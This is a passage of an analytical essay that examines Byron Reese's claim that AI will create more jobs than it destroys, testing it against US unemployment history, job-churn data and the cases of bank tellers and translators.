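# Byron Reese's case against mass technological unemployment from AI and robots

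## What Reese claims and what the claim depends on

Byron Reese is a technology entrepreneur from Austin, Texas, who has founded and sold several companies and used to run Gigaom, a technology research firm. He hosted Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI* and wrote *The Fourth Age* (2018), a popular book about how AI and robots will affect human life. He says AI will be "the greatest job engine the world has ever seen." He expects it to destroy some jobs, as earlier technology did, but to create more than it destroys, leaving too few people to do the work.

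Reese argues against the fear of technological unemployment. Reese (2018) takes the definition from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1930 of unemployment that arises because ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Every economy has job churn, in which some jobs continually disappear and others appear. Churn can be brutal for the people in it without raising the total number out of work. Technological unemployment begins only when machines replace labour faster than employers find new uses for it, so neither a list of jobs that machines have destroyed nor a list of jobs that technology has created is enough to show whether Reese is right.

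### Three possibilities and a question about human nature

*The Fourth Age* offers three possibilities: machines take all jobs, some jobs, or none. Reese explained them to Debra Ruh, a podcaster who works on disability and employment. If machines take some jobs, people whom employers regard as low-skilled can no longer compete and become a permanent underclass, as in a Depression that never ends. Reese associates the possibility that machines take all jobs with Silicon Valley, where many people expect computers to eventually learn any new skill faster than a human can. Pilots, architects, actors and politicians would then all lose their jobs. The third possibility, "none", means that mass unemployment never comes, though Reese agrees that particular jobs vanish all the time.

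Reese told the journalist Chris Wiltz (2018), in *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, that experts disagree so widely about which of these will happen because they believe different things, even though they know the same things. The belief he cares about most concerns what a human being is. In an interview with Tonya Hall (2019), in *Robots will not take over most jobs*, he offered three choices. You may be a machine, with nothing happening in you except physics and chemistry. You may be an animal, a mechanical body with life in it, which nobody fully understands. Or you may be a human in some further sense, with consciousness or perhaps a soul. Reese told the host of Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, a podcast episode named after the book, that the jobs question "just boils down to" this one. In his view, if people are machines, someone will eventually build a mechanical person and keep improving it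 until it does our jobs better than we do. If people are not machines, he thinks no machine can ever do what a person does.

This step is shaky. Reese illustrates consciousness by saying that a thermometer measures temperature but cannot feel warm. But anyone who wants to know the temperature needs only the thermometer. Employers mostly pay for results, and a machine could produce those without having any inner life. Reese says that consciousness must be connected to intelligence somehow, but he offers this as a conviction and gives no argument for it. The inference is also weak in the other direction. Even if people are machines, it doesn't follow that anyone will build an equivalent soon, or one that costs less than employing a waiter.

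Reese told Ruh that he personally believes there will be no mass unemployment. When the trade editor Craig Johnson asked him to choose among the three possibilities, he replied, "I don't think we have anything to worry about." Reese also told Ruh that he keeps his own answers out of the book, because what matters is how the reader answers, and the speakers' agency Gotham Artists advertises a talk in which he teaches audiences to apply their own beliefs. But the book still leans towards his view on jobs. The passage on job losses that Gigaom published as an excerpt ends with the judgement that new technology is unlikely to be "different enough in nature" to end two hundred years of plentiful jobs and rising wages.

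### The argument in four premises

Reese makes his case mostly through anecdotes and analogies. Underneath them the argument looks like this:

1. New technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment, though it has destroyed a great many jobs.
2. Technology raises labour productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, and higher productivity creates demand for more work.
3. Most jobs contain things that machines cannot do.
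4. AI does not differ enough from steam, electricity or the assembly line to break the pattern.

Therefore AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment.

The first premise is about history, and Reese supports it with about 250 years of American employment and an estimate of the normal "half-life" of a job. The second is about economics. If productivity were bad for workers, Reese told Johnson, we ought to pass a law making everyone work with one arm tied behind their back. Such a law would create jobs, he said on the Squirro podcast, but they would pay badly because each worker would produce so little. A third arm would have the opposite effect. He also points out that a forklift operator earns more than someone who carries bricks.

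That is a good argument about the forklift operator's wages, but it applies less to the other carriers, whom the forklift replaced. To cover them, Reese needs the standard economic reply that people who expect them to stay idle commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Suppose ten bakers make all the bread a town eats, and a new oven lets five of them do it. Bread gets cheaper, households spend what they save on shoes or haircuts, and the shoemaker and the barber take on staff, so the town has not permanently lost five jobs.

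But the reply shows only that the amount of work can grow, not that people will do the extra work. If the firm that sold the oven also sells a machine that makes shoes, the households' new spending may employ hardly anyone. The writer Calum Chace calls this worry "peak horse" in the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, where he is criticizing the general argument, not Reese. Demand for transport grew enormously after engines arrived, but horses did not get the extra work. Some economists are still hopeful. Kellogg (2026), Northwestern University's business school, reports the economist Ben Jones's argument that AI is unlikely to take all our jobs. Jones's example is the combine harvester, which let far fewer people harvest far more corn, raised farmers' incomes and moved the workforce into other sectors, "not without some pain". He was not discussing Reese either, but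 his example has the same structure as Reese's.

The third premise depends on the difference between a task, which is one activity within a job, and an occupation, which is a kind of job made up of many tasks. Reese thinks that machines take over tasks and that most occupations survive the loss. He reads the famous estimate that 47 percent of US employment is at risk as being about tasks rather than whole occupations. He gave Johnson some rules of thumb for identifying the occupations that machines could take over entirely. A machine can probably do a job if two people would do it identically, if it never varies from day to day, or if it takes less than a second of thought. Data entry and toll collection qualify. Plumbing does not, because a plumber has to move around in unfamiliar places, and neither does work that requires creativity or empathy.

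On Reese's account, a job's pay is a poor guide to how safe it is from automation. Popular Electronics' *The Fourth Age* (2018), a review of Reese's book, quotes his comparison between a waiter and a radiologist who reads CT scans. The waiter's job is harder for a robot because it takes hundreds of skills, from spotting rancid meat to cleaning up after a baby, while the radiologist's work is "just data in, probabilities out".

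Even if he is right about that, an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it. If software does half the work of ten radiologists, the hospital may keep five, unless cheaper scans lead doctors to order twice as many. So the third premise supports his conclusion about employment only in combination with the second, which accounts for the extra demand.

### Who gets the new jobs

Reese argues that when a new skilled job opens, workers can each move up a notch. When a new post for a geneticist opens, he told Hall, a college professor takes it, a high school biology teacher takes the professor's job, and the school hires its substitute teacher full time. He therefore thinks critics are being misleading when they ask, as they often do, whether a fast-food order taker is really going to become a geneticist. His argument depends on everyone being able to do a job slightly harder than their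 present one, which he firmly believes they can. Gotham Artists quotes him as saying that when 90 percent of people farmed, the rest would have laughed at the idea of farmers becoming lab technicians or marketing directors, yet people farmed "because we needed farmers, not because that was all they could do".

The chain explains how someone can benefit from a job they could never do themselves, but it does not add any jobs. One new geneticist's job moves one person up at each step and leaves one vacancy at the bottom, so a thousand redundant order takers need a thousand new jobs somewhere above them. Reese's claim that "everybody gets a promotion" is true only of the people along the chain.

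The example of the waiter and the radiologist is also in tension with the chain of promotions. The chain works when technology destroys bad jobs and creates good ones, which is how Reese described 250 years of economic history to Ruh. If radiology is easier to automate than waiting tables, AI will eliminate some good jobs, and the people who held them will compete for lower-level work with those already doing it. Reese grants "some truth" to the usual assumption that low-skilled workers go first, but he doesn't explain how workers would move up where that assumption is false.

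Reese still predicts a labour shortage. Gotham Artists quotes him as saying that the problem of the future will be "a shortage of humans to take advantage of all of the opportunities". His main supporting example is the internet. He argues that a far-sighted person who was shown the first popular web browser, and told that two billion people would be using the web in 25 years, would have correctly foreseen trouble for travel agents, stockbrokers and newspapers. But nobody would have foreseen Google, eBay, Airbnb or the many other businesses that followed. If merely connecting computers led to all those businesses, Reese asks, what will happen when a technology makes everybody smarter?

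The story is a fair warning about lists of doomed occupations, because job losses are easier to foresee than job gains. But it gives no reason to think that the unseen gains are always larger. A shortage of people is also a much stronger claim than the absence of mass unemployment. It requires demand for human work to grow faster than the supply of workers, and Reese's four premises don't establish that it will.

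### What happens if general AI arrives

Everything so far concerns narrow AI, which does particular tasks, such as filtering spam or choosing a route through traffic. General AI could do any mental work that a person can, like Reese's examples of Commander Data from *Star Trek* and C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

If general AI arrives, the third premise fails for all mental work. Physical jobs would last for as long as robots remained clumsy or expensive, so plumbers would keep their jobs longer than accountants. The fourth premise also fails, because a general AI could learn new kinds of work as well as people could. Steam engines and assembly lines could not, so the people they displaced were able to move into other work. Productivity would still rise, and people would still want more goods and services, but this demand would no longer have to be demand for human labour, which the second premise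 requires. The historical record would still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to the future.

Reese accepts most of this, so much of his case depends on his doubt that anyone can build such a thing. Among the reasons he gave Wiltz was transfer learning, the ability to carry knowledge from one situation to another, which he did not believe machine learning could ever produce. For example, a person told about a trout in a river and an identical trout in a jar of formaldehyde can say at once whether they weigh the same, smell the same or have the same temperature, without ever having compared two such fish. He also pointed to the nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers at the OpenWorm project had tried to reproduce its behaviour in a computer and still did not know whether it was possible. He saw little prospect of engineering a human mind if we cannot model a worm or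 even agree on what intelligence is.

The trout example no longer holds, because language models trained by machine learning now answer such questions easily. The worm is better evidence, but only against copying a brain neuron by neuron, which is not what AI developers mostly do. Reese allowed that general AI might be evolved even if nobody could engineer it. This is a large concession, because developers train a modern neural network and then try to find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities piece by piece. In 2018 he told Wiltz that he did not exactly disbelieve in general AI, but on the Squirro podcast, in about 2022, he was "in the no camp".

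By Reese's count, 97 of 100 guests on his podcast *Voices in AI* thought general AI was possible. They were much less sure that anyone was on the way to building it. Reese told Wiltz that most of them did not expect existing techniques to lead to it, and a year later he told Hall that they were evenly split on whether the work had even begun. Some guests also disagreed with him about jobs. He began asking them to name one job that technology had eliminated in the past five years, and he could not think of one himself. This is a weak test, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing.

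The argument could also fail without general AI, if a collection of narrow systems together covered most of what employers pay for. Reese thought most jobs were safe because humans are versatile, whereas computers, he told Johnson, "can't handle anything that they hadn't been explicitly programmed to handle". This was already a doubtful description of machine learning when he gave it, and it is plainly wrong about language models, which people use every day for tasks that no programmer anticipated. Some jobs may still be safe for other reasons.

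### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers in 2018 largely liked the book, and few of them examined its argument about jobs closely. Popular Electronics found Reese's conclusions counterintuitive but right. A short New York Times notice, reprinted in the Star Tribune, praised him for making readers face difficult questions, including who would benefit if robots took all the jobs, and left those questions open. The reviewer for Inside Higher Ed accepted Reese's optimism outright and told students to worry about debt and graduation before they worried about robots. The reviewer complained only that smart machines were arriving too slowly, citing the trouble people had getting conference projectors to work.

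The technology analyst Rob Enderle was more sceptical. In IT Business Edge's *The AI Primer That Everyone Should Read*, from July 2018, he called the book brilliant but expected its picture of the future to be wrong, because there were "way too many moving parts" for anyone to predict accurately. Enderle agreed that AI would create a huge number of jobs. But he also took from the book that the present rate of change is unprecedented, so that "this time it could be far tougher", which is a reason to doubt that AI is like earlier technology. He thought that a great many people are too inflexible to adapt, and this gives some reason to doubt Reese's claim that everyone can move up a notch.

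Reese made his detailed statements about jobs between 2018 and about 2022, roughly before ChatGPT. He remained optimistic about AI afterwards. *Worried about AI?*, an episode of the podcast Unpacking the Digital Shelf that followed his 2023 book *We Are Agora*, billed him as "93% sure" that listeners need not worry, but this referred to AI in general and was not a new forecast about employment. In about 2024, he discussed AI and work on VUX World's *Esteemed author, Byron Reese, discusses the impact of AI*. The programme notes include the question of why someone's view of reality, as one kind of stuff or two, determines what they think computers can do.

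## Two centuries of US unemployment and the half-life of a job

Most of Reese's historical case rests on one statistic. He told Hall that US unemployment has stayed between 5 and 10 percent for 250 years, except in the Depression. During that time, he said, steam replaced animal power, and electricity and the assembly line arrived, "and yet, unemployment never went up." He told Wiltz, more loosely, that unemployment had "remained steady" for 200 years.

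Reese thinks that about half of all jobs disappear every 50 years, but that unemployment can stay flat because the chain of promotions that ends with a new geneticist lets everyone move up a level.

### How far back the numbers go

The United States did not exist 250 years before Reese spoke to Hall, and nobody measured its unemployment until long after its founding. The government's household survey, the source of the modern rate, began in 1940, and economists pieced together earlier figures from censuses, industry records and state reports. The reference table by Carter, in *Labor force, employment, and unemployment*, starts in 1890. History News Network's *Just How Bad is 6% Unemployment?* calls figures from before then "unavailable or unreliable", though Vernon (1994), in *Unemployment Rates in Postbellum America*, estimated annual rates back to 1869. Reese therefore has about 150 years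 of figures, and only the last 80 or so come from regularly asking people whether they have work.

It isn't clear what an unemployment rate would mean for the missing century. The economist Stanley Lebergott (1957) pointed out in *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* that joblessness on farms usually takes the form of underemployment, where people stay on the farm with too little to do. A low unemployment rate in a nation of farmers is therefore very little evidence about how machines affected work.

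Britain, which industrialised first, offers some indirect support. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* reports that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. But steam power spread so slowly that the mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s, so these years are weak evidence that workers can cope with fast change.

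### Is the 5 to 10 percent band right?

Reese's claim about the range of unemployment isn't accurate, although most of the errors help his case. The upper limit is harder to check because economists disagree about the 1890s. Lebergott's estimates put unemployment at 18.4 percent in 1894 and above 10 percent for six years in a row, long before the Depression.

The economist Christina Romer, in *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data*, argued that Lebergott's method exaggerated slumps. For several large industries, he had assumed that employment falls as fast as output. But firms are slow to fire people in bad years, and some workers who lose their jobs stop looking and are no longer counted as unemployed. Romer measured the error by applying his methods to the years after 1948, for which good data exist. They made the average swing in unemployment look more than one and a half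 times as large as it was. She then used the relationship between the good and bad postwar figures to correct the historical ones.

Her corrected series still has unemployment above 10 percent from 1894 to 1898, peaking at 12.4 percent, though she warned that her correction was especially doubtful for that decade. Vernon's annual rates, which the economics blog Social Democracy for the 21st Century (2012) reproduces, peak at 8.2 percent, so by his figures the 1890s fall within Reese's range.

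Unemployment fell below the 5 percent floor in every one of these series. It did so in 17 of the 41 years from 1890 to 1930 on Romer's figures, in 12 of the 20 years from 1880 to 1899 on Vernon's, and in 14 of the 35 years from 1948 to 1982 on the official rates that Romer lists. According to Wikipedia's *Unemployment in the United States*, the monthly rate rose from 3.5 percent in September 2019 to 14.7 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy.

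Reese's argument requires only that unemployment did not drift upwards as technology improved, not that it stayed within the band. That weaker claim is well supported. According to Lumen Learning's economics textbook, unemployment has shown no long-term trend in either direction since 1900, even though the population more than quadrupled and women went from 18 percent of the paid workforce to nearly half.

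Reese makes an exception for the Depression. It would normally be suspicious to leave out the worst decade on record, when unemployment was above 14 percent in every year from 1931 to 1940 and peaked at 24.9 percent, by Lebergott's figures. But the rate was down to 1.2 percent by 1944 although the machines were still there, which counts against technology as the cause. It took a world war to create the demand for workers, however, so the recovery is poor evidence that displaced people find new work without help.

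### People the rate leaves out

A person generally has to be looking for work to count as unemployed, so the rate leaves out people who give up looking and those who retire early because nobody will hire them. Lebergott noticed that many women who lost jobs left the labour force instead of becoming unemployed, so demand for labour could fall a good deal without a matching rise in the rate. The rate also doesn't reflect hours worked, so it would be zero if machines halved the work and everyone kept a job at half the hours.

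These gaps could hide a slow loss of work, but they don't seem to hide a collapse. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, report that the share of the population in work is substantially higher than in 1964, when President Johnson set up a national commission on automation. Since 2000, however, total hours worked have grown by about 16 percent, less than the population's growth of about 20 percent, because a slightly smaller share of people take part in the labour force and those with jobs work slightly shorter hours. Those figures don't separate people who wanted more leisure from people who couldn't find more work.

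### The arithmetic of a half-life

Reese told the Virginia Economic Review that he had "spent a lot of time" trying to work out the half-life of a job and thought it was about 50 years. He didn't explain how he reached that figure. He must mean kinds of work, because firms close far more than half of their individual positions over 50 years.

Others have guessed slower rates. The investor Joe Lonsdale estimates that replacing half of US jobs takes 60 to 90 years. The economist Brad DeLong estimates in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* that about a fifth of the economy is transformed every thirty years. If jobs changed at the same pace, their half-life would be about 93 years.

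If jobs disappear at a steady rate with a half-life of H years, the share lost after t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/H). This formula allows a comparison between these guesses and the popular version of the forecast Reese is arguing against, that 47 percent of jobs will vanish in 20 years.

| Half-life | Jobs lost each year | Jobs lost in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90 years (Lonsdale's slowest) | 0.8% | 14% |
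| 60 years (Lonsdale's fastest) | 1.1% | 21% |
| 50 years (Reese) | 1.4% | 24% |
| 22 years (the popular forecast) | 3.1% | 47% |

By Reese's own figure, losing a quarter of all jobs in 20 years is normal, and the popular forecast is a little more than twice that pace. That makes the forecast sound less outlandish than he suggests. But if the true half-life is 90 years, the forecast is about four times the normal pace, so the comparison depends heavily on a figure he hasn't shown how he derived.

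Doubling the pace could also more than double the damage. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. An economy that loses 1.4 percent of its jobs a year could in principle avoid layoffs by not replacing some of the people who retire. At 3.1 percent it couldn't, because more jobs would disappear than workers would retire. Real losses are never spread so evenly, and an occupation that shrinks through retirement still shuts out young people who would have entered it.

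### How fast the labour market has really changed

Deming and colleagues offer the best check on Reese's view of history, because they measured job churn with census data going back to 1880. They sorted workers into 20 broad groups, calculated how much each group's share of total employment changed over a decade, and added up the changes, counting falls as positive numbers. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment, which adds 1.7 points to the decade's churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds another 1.4.

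The index doesn't measure the half-life of jobs. A typist who becomes a receptionist stays inside one broad group and adds nothing to the index, and a group's share can fall while its number of workers rises. So we can't use the index to check whether 50 years is right, but we can use it to test what Reese told Hall, that automation did not seem any more disruptive than electricity or the assembly line had been.

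He was right about the period he was looking at. Deming and colleagues found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since 1880. The most disruptive years were 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, clerical work grew rapidly, and transport occupations shrank from 15 to 8 percent of employment as cars took over from railways. Yet unemployment averaged only 4.8 percent from 1948 to 1973, according to Romer's figures. I think these decades support Reese's case better than any others, because the labour market was changing fastest and there was still plenty of work.

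Farming is the most dramatic case. It employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900, around 3 percent by 1970, and less than 2 percent today. Deming and colleagues put the decline at 20 to 25 percent of its remaining share per decade, so the share halved every 24 to 31 years. The popular forecast implies a half-life of 22 years, so the economy as a whole would have to lose its existing jobs faster than farming lost its share of employment during a century of mechanization.

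The calm may have ended. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly higher still when Deming and colleagues extended the measure to 2024. The pandemic explains some of this, but how much is unknown. Some of it started before the pandemic. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy as a whole had added more than 19 million jobs.

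### Do workers really move up a notch?

In the Virginia Economic Review, Reese imagined a bar graph of jobs, with fast-food order takers on the far left and geneticists on the far right. Technology destroys jobs on the left and creates them on the right, so everybody moves one place to the right.

For much of recent history, middle-paid jobs have declined instead. Deming and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2010 employment grew strongly in low-paid and high-paid occupations and shrank in those between them, such as factory and clerical work. A machinist who loses a job in that kind of market may find that most of the available jobs they could get pay less. EconoFact's *Winners and Losers from Technological Change* (2026) reports that farm work gave way to better-paid factory work early in the twentieth century, but that as manufacturing jobs shrank more recently, workers moved into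 lower-paid services.

The pattern has since turned in Reese's favour. From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of their share of employment, and high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4. That looks a lot like his bar graph, but it doesn't show what happened to individual workers, which is what his chain is about. The share of well-paid jobs can rise because graduates take the new ones while laid-off shop assistants drop out of work altogether.

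Evidence that follows individuals is much less encouraging. WorkRise (2023) cites research finding that men who lose their jobs in mass layoffs, where at least 30 percent of a workforce is let go, lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings. The harm is worse when unemployment is already high. These losses conflict with the idea that everybody gets a promotion.

Reese concedes part of this. He told the Virginia Economic Review that people find it unsettling when the way they make their living changes, however often they are told they will just shift up a notch, and that reassurance should not come at the expense of admitting that "it's very disorienting." His concession is about how change feels, but the layoff studies show that workers also lose money.

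AI may also be eliminating entry-level jobs in some well-paid careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as a bad year. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

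Other researchers have found much less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but tentative signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young ones.

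These findings are compatible because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without firing anybody, which can hurt new graduates without showing up in the averages. This complicates Reese's argument, because his chain needs a steady supply of people with experience in the job one level below. If schools stop hiring substitute teachers, they will eventually have trouble finding biology teachers.

### What if AI does the new jobs too?

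People have worried for two centuries that machines would hurt workers. Mokyr (2022) recounts how the economist David Ricardo first believed that machinery was good for everyone, but decided by 1821 that it was often "very injurious" to workers. Reese collects later warnings from 1930, 1978 and 1995. Johnson's commission recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through a wave of automation that never came. Because these alarms proved false, some scepticism about the next one is fair.

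But earlier machines could not do the new jobs that displaced workers moved into, and AI might be able to, even if it falls short of general AI. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* raises the concern that the jobs people can easily retrain for may be even easier to automate than the ones they lost.

The futurist Martin Ford made a version of this argument in *Rise of the Robots*, published three years before Reese's *The Fourth Age*. According to the podcast Modern CTO, Ford argues that more training and education will not work this time and that the result could be massive unemployment. But Fortune (2015) reported that he doubted there would be massive unemployment and expected a wider gap in pay instead.

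In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over more complex tasks. In their model, wages can keep rising indefinitely if there is always harder work that people can do and machines can't yet, but wages collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Even if Reese had data for all of his 250 years, it would fit both scenarios equally well, because no machine in that time came near the limit.

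Optimists reply that the limit is a long way off in practice. Ben Jones argues, in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only humans can clear. If software drafts a building's plans in a minute but a person still has to settle a dispute with the neighbours, the person's work becomes the scarce part of the project and commands a good price. Jones makes an exception for mediocre AI. Deming and colleagues describe a similar danger from what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technology. An automated checkout, for example, replaces a cashier but raises productivity so little that it creates hardly any new spending to employ the cashier elsewhere.

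The other reply is that new technology spreads slowly. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and 20 years later only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting. Deming and colleagues expect AI's effects to unfold over decades too. Reese agrees. He told the Virginia Economic Review that if all AI development stopped tomorrow, it would probably take 30 years to do everything we already know how to do. I find this only partly reassuring, because electricity needed power stations, wiring and rebuilt factories, whereas a firm can put a language model on the computers it already owns.

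### The US labour market in late 2026

So far there is no mass unemployment. HRD America (December 2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, reported a November unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, below Reese's band. However, hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 60,000 a year. Reese's half-life implies that about 2.2 million of the roughly 160 million US jobs disappear in a normal year, so the layoffs blamed on AI equal less than 3 percent of normal job losses. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

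The layoff count is a rough guide, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it is the reason. It also leaves out people companies decided not to hire, and stalled hiring hurts people looking for their first job most.

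## Bank tellers, translators and the claim that productivity creates work

The historical record can show that displaced workers found other work, but not why. Reese's explanation, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Be the Greatest Jobs Engine*, a 2018 article for Entrepreneur, is that when technology lowers the cost of something, people either buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. In both cases somebody has to produce what they buy, so there is still demand for labour.

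He expects AI to do this on a larger scale than earlier technology because it "effectively makes anyone who uses it smarter", and so raises productivity in almost any job. If higher productivity hurt workers, his imaginary law tying one arm behind everyone's back would help them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hundred workers each make 10 chairs a day and earn $100 a day. Ignoring timber and tools, a chair costs $10 to make and sells for $10, so customers spend $10,000 a day on 1,000 chairs. Then a new machine lets each worker make 20 chairs a day, and the price falls to $5. The number of jobs then depends on how many chairs people buy at the new price.

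| Chairs sold per day | Chair makers needed | Daily spending on chairs | Jobs gained or lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | $5,000 | +50 |
| 1,500 | 75 | $7,500 | +25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | $10,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | $15,000 | −50 |

Each worker now makes twice as many chairs, so employment in chair making rises if sales more than double and falls if they don't double. The last column assumes that customers spend every dollar they save on other things, and that each $100 of that spending pays for a day of someone's work.

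On those assumptions, the total is 100 jobs in every row. That supports Reese's claim that there will be no mass unemployment, but not his claim that AI will be a great job engine. The town gains cheaper chairs. Reese made this point when he told Johnson that he works no harder than his great-grandparents did but lives much more lavishly.

The assumptions can also fail. The chair company might keep the price at $10 and take the difference as profit, customers might spend their savings on things that machines make, or the laid-off chair makers might be unable to do the new jobs.

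Sales can grow enough to save an occupation. In *Toil and Technology*, Boston University economist Bessen (2015) reports that power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers increased. If each weaver produced about 50 times as much cloth per hour, the mills' output must have grown more than fiftyfold. Some of that cloth presumably replaced what families had woven at home, but most of the growth came from people buying far more cloth once it was cheap.

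Few products have that much room to grow. Someone may want to go from one shirt to ten, but probably not from thirty to fifteen hundred. Bessen also reports that manufacturing lost 5 million jobs over three decades, while the rest of the economy added enough jobs to offset the loss. This is consistent with the second route, in which people spend the savings elsewhere.

Reese's example of unforeseen internet businesses belongs to that second route, because nobody knows where people will spend their savings. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) confirms the decline in travel agents, counting almost 270,000 in the United States in 1990 and more than 210,000 jobs lost since. But several of the companies Reese names created work because their services still needed people, such as Uber's drivers and Etsy's craft sellers. A future business could be just as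 hard to foresee and hire far fewer people, for instance if it ran a fleet of driverless cars.

### Bank tellers

Reese uses the cash machine to illustrate the first route, in which customers buy more of whatever got cheaper. He wrote in 2018 that there were "more tellers now than when ATMs were widely released", because ATMs made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

Bessen made this story famous among economists. He reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because they could get to know customers and sell them other services. Reese similarly told the Virginia Economic Review that the teller's job had become "kind of a relationship job".

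But Bessen's two figures imply slightly fewer tellers. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, which is 7 percent fewer. Banks would have needed about 54 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. This check is rough because it leaves out branches outside cities, and Bessen himself claims only that teller jobs did not decrease. Chace did a similar calculation in *The ATM automation meme*, in reply to a talk by the economist David Autor, not to Reese. Banks expanded partly because branches had become cheaper, but also because Congress made it easier in 1994 to open them in other states.

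Whether Reese was right in 2018 depends on when ATMs were "widely released". Brookings counts 472,000 tellers in 2018. That was more than 10 percent above the figure for 2000 and well above the figure for 1970, which the University of Michigan's Ford School puts at just under 300,000. But it was slightly below the figure for 1990, and below the 500,000 that MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016) gives for 1980. Banks first installed ATMs in the 1970s but began adding them rapidly only in the mid-1990s, so the phrase could refer to almost any of these years.

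The number of bank tellers was already falling when Reese made his claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 607,960 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and 423,570 in May 2020. Its latest count, in *Tellers*, is 339,200 for 2025, and it projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035. Reese's claim is now true only if the comparison starts in the early 1970s.

The decline began when technology started making branches unnecessary rather than cheaper to run. A customer who deposits a cheque by phone has no reason to visit a branch. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that the number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Reese's mechanism therefore held for bank tellers at first but failed a few decades later.

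Reese could have foreseen some of this. According to Bankrate (2019), the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast in 2017 that teller jobs would fall by about 8 percent through 2026, and they fell by slightly more than that within a year. The Bureau had made a worse mistake in its projections for 2010 to 2020, when it expected the number of tellers to grow by 1 percent to 567,300, about a third more than it counted in May 2020. Brookings was also too confident when it wrote in 2019 that tellers and ATMs would probably continue to coexist, because more than a quarter of the teller jobs it counted have since disappeared.

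Bessen uses the ATM story to argue that automation "can and often does" increase jobs, not that it always does, according to remarks quoted in Quality Digest.

### Translators

Reese's other main example is translation. He wrote in 2018 that AI was getting very good at it, yet demand for human translators was "skyrocketing", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He argued that nearly free basic translation lets companies do more business abroad, which creates more of the subtle work that only people can do.

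The figure behind this was a forecast by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported at the time that the Bureau expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 18 percent, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, compared with 7 percent for all occupations. The forecast looked about right for several years, and Slator gives the Bureau's estimate for 2023 as 78,300. But the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* puts the number at 73,900 in 2025 and projects growth of only 2 percent over the next ten years, which would leave the occupation smaller in 2035 than in 2023.

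Even these figures may make translators' prospects look better than they are, because they include interpreters, who work with spoken or signed language. The Bureau expects video calls to increase demand for sign language interpreters, and it expects the military to need more interpreters too. It mentions translators and localisers when it discusses AI, which is making their work more efficient, though it thinks machines still can't match people in most cases.

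The total also can't show what would have happened without machine translation. Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the two researchers behind the 47 percent estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes tried to find out in *Lost in Translation* (2025). They compared US local labour markets that had adopted Google Translate to different degrees. Where use rose by one percentage point more, growth in translator employment was about 0.7 points lower. They estimate that the country had about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 as a result. If they are right, machine translation was slowing the occupation's growth in the same years that Reese credited it with causing that growth.

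Reese was right about the first half of his mechanism. Research reported by Fortune in May 2026 found that international exports on eBay rose by 17.5 percent when the site began translating listings automatically. But those sales didn't need a human translator, which is why they were so cheap to make. Cheaper translation can increase trade a great deal without increasing the work left for translators.

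### Call centres and the rest of Reese's list

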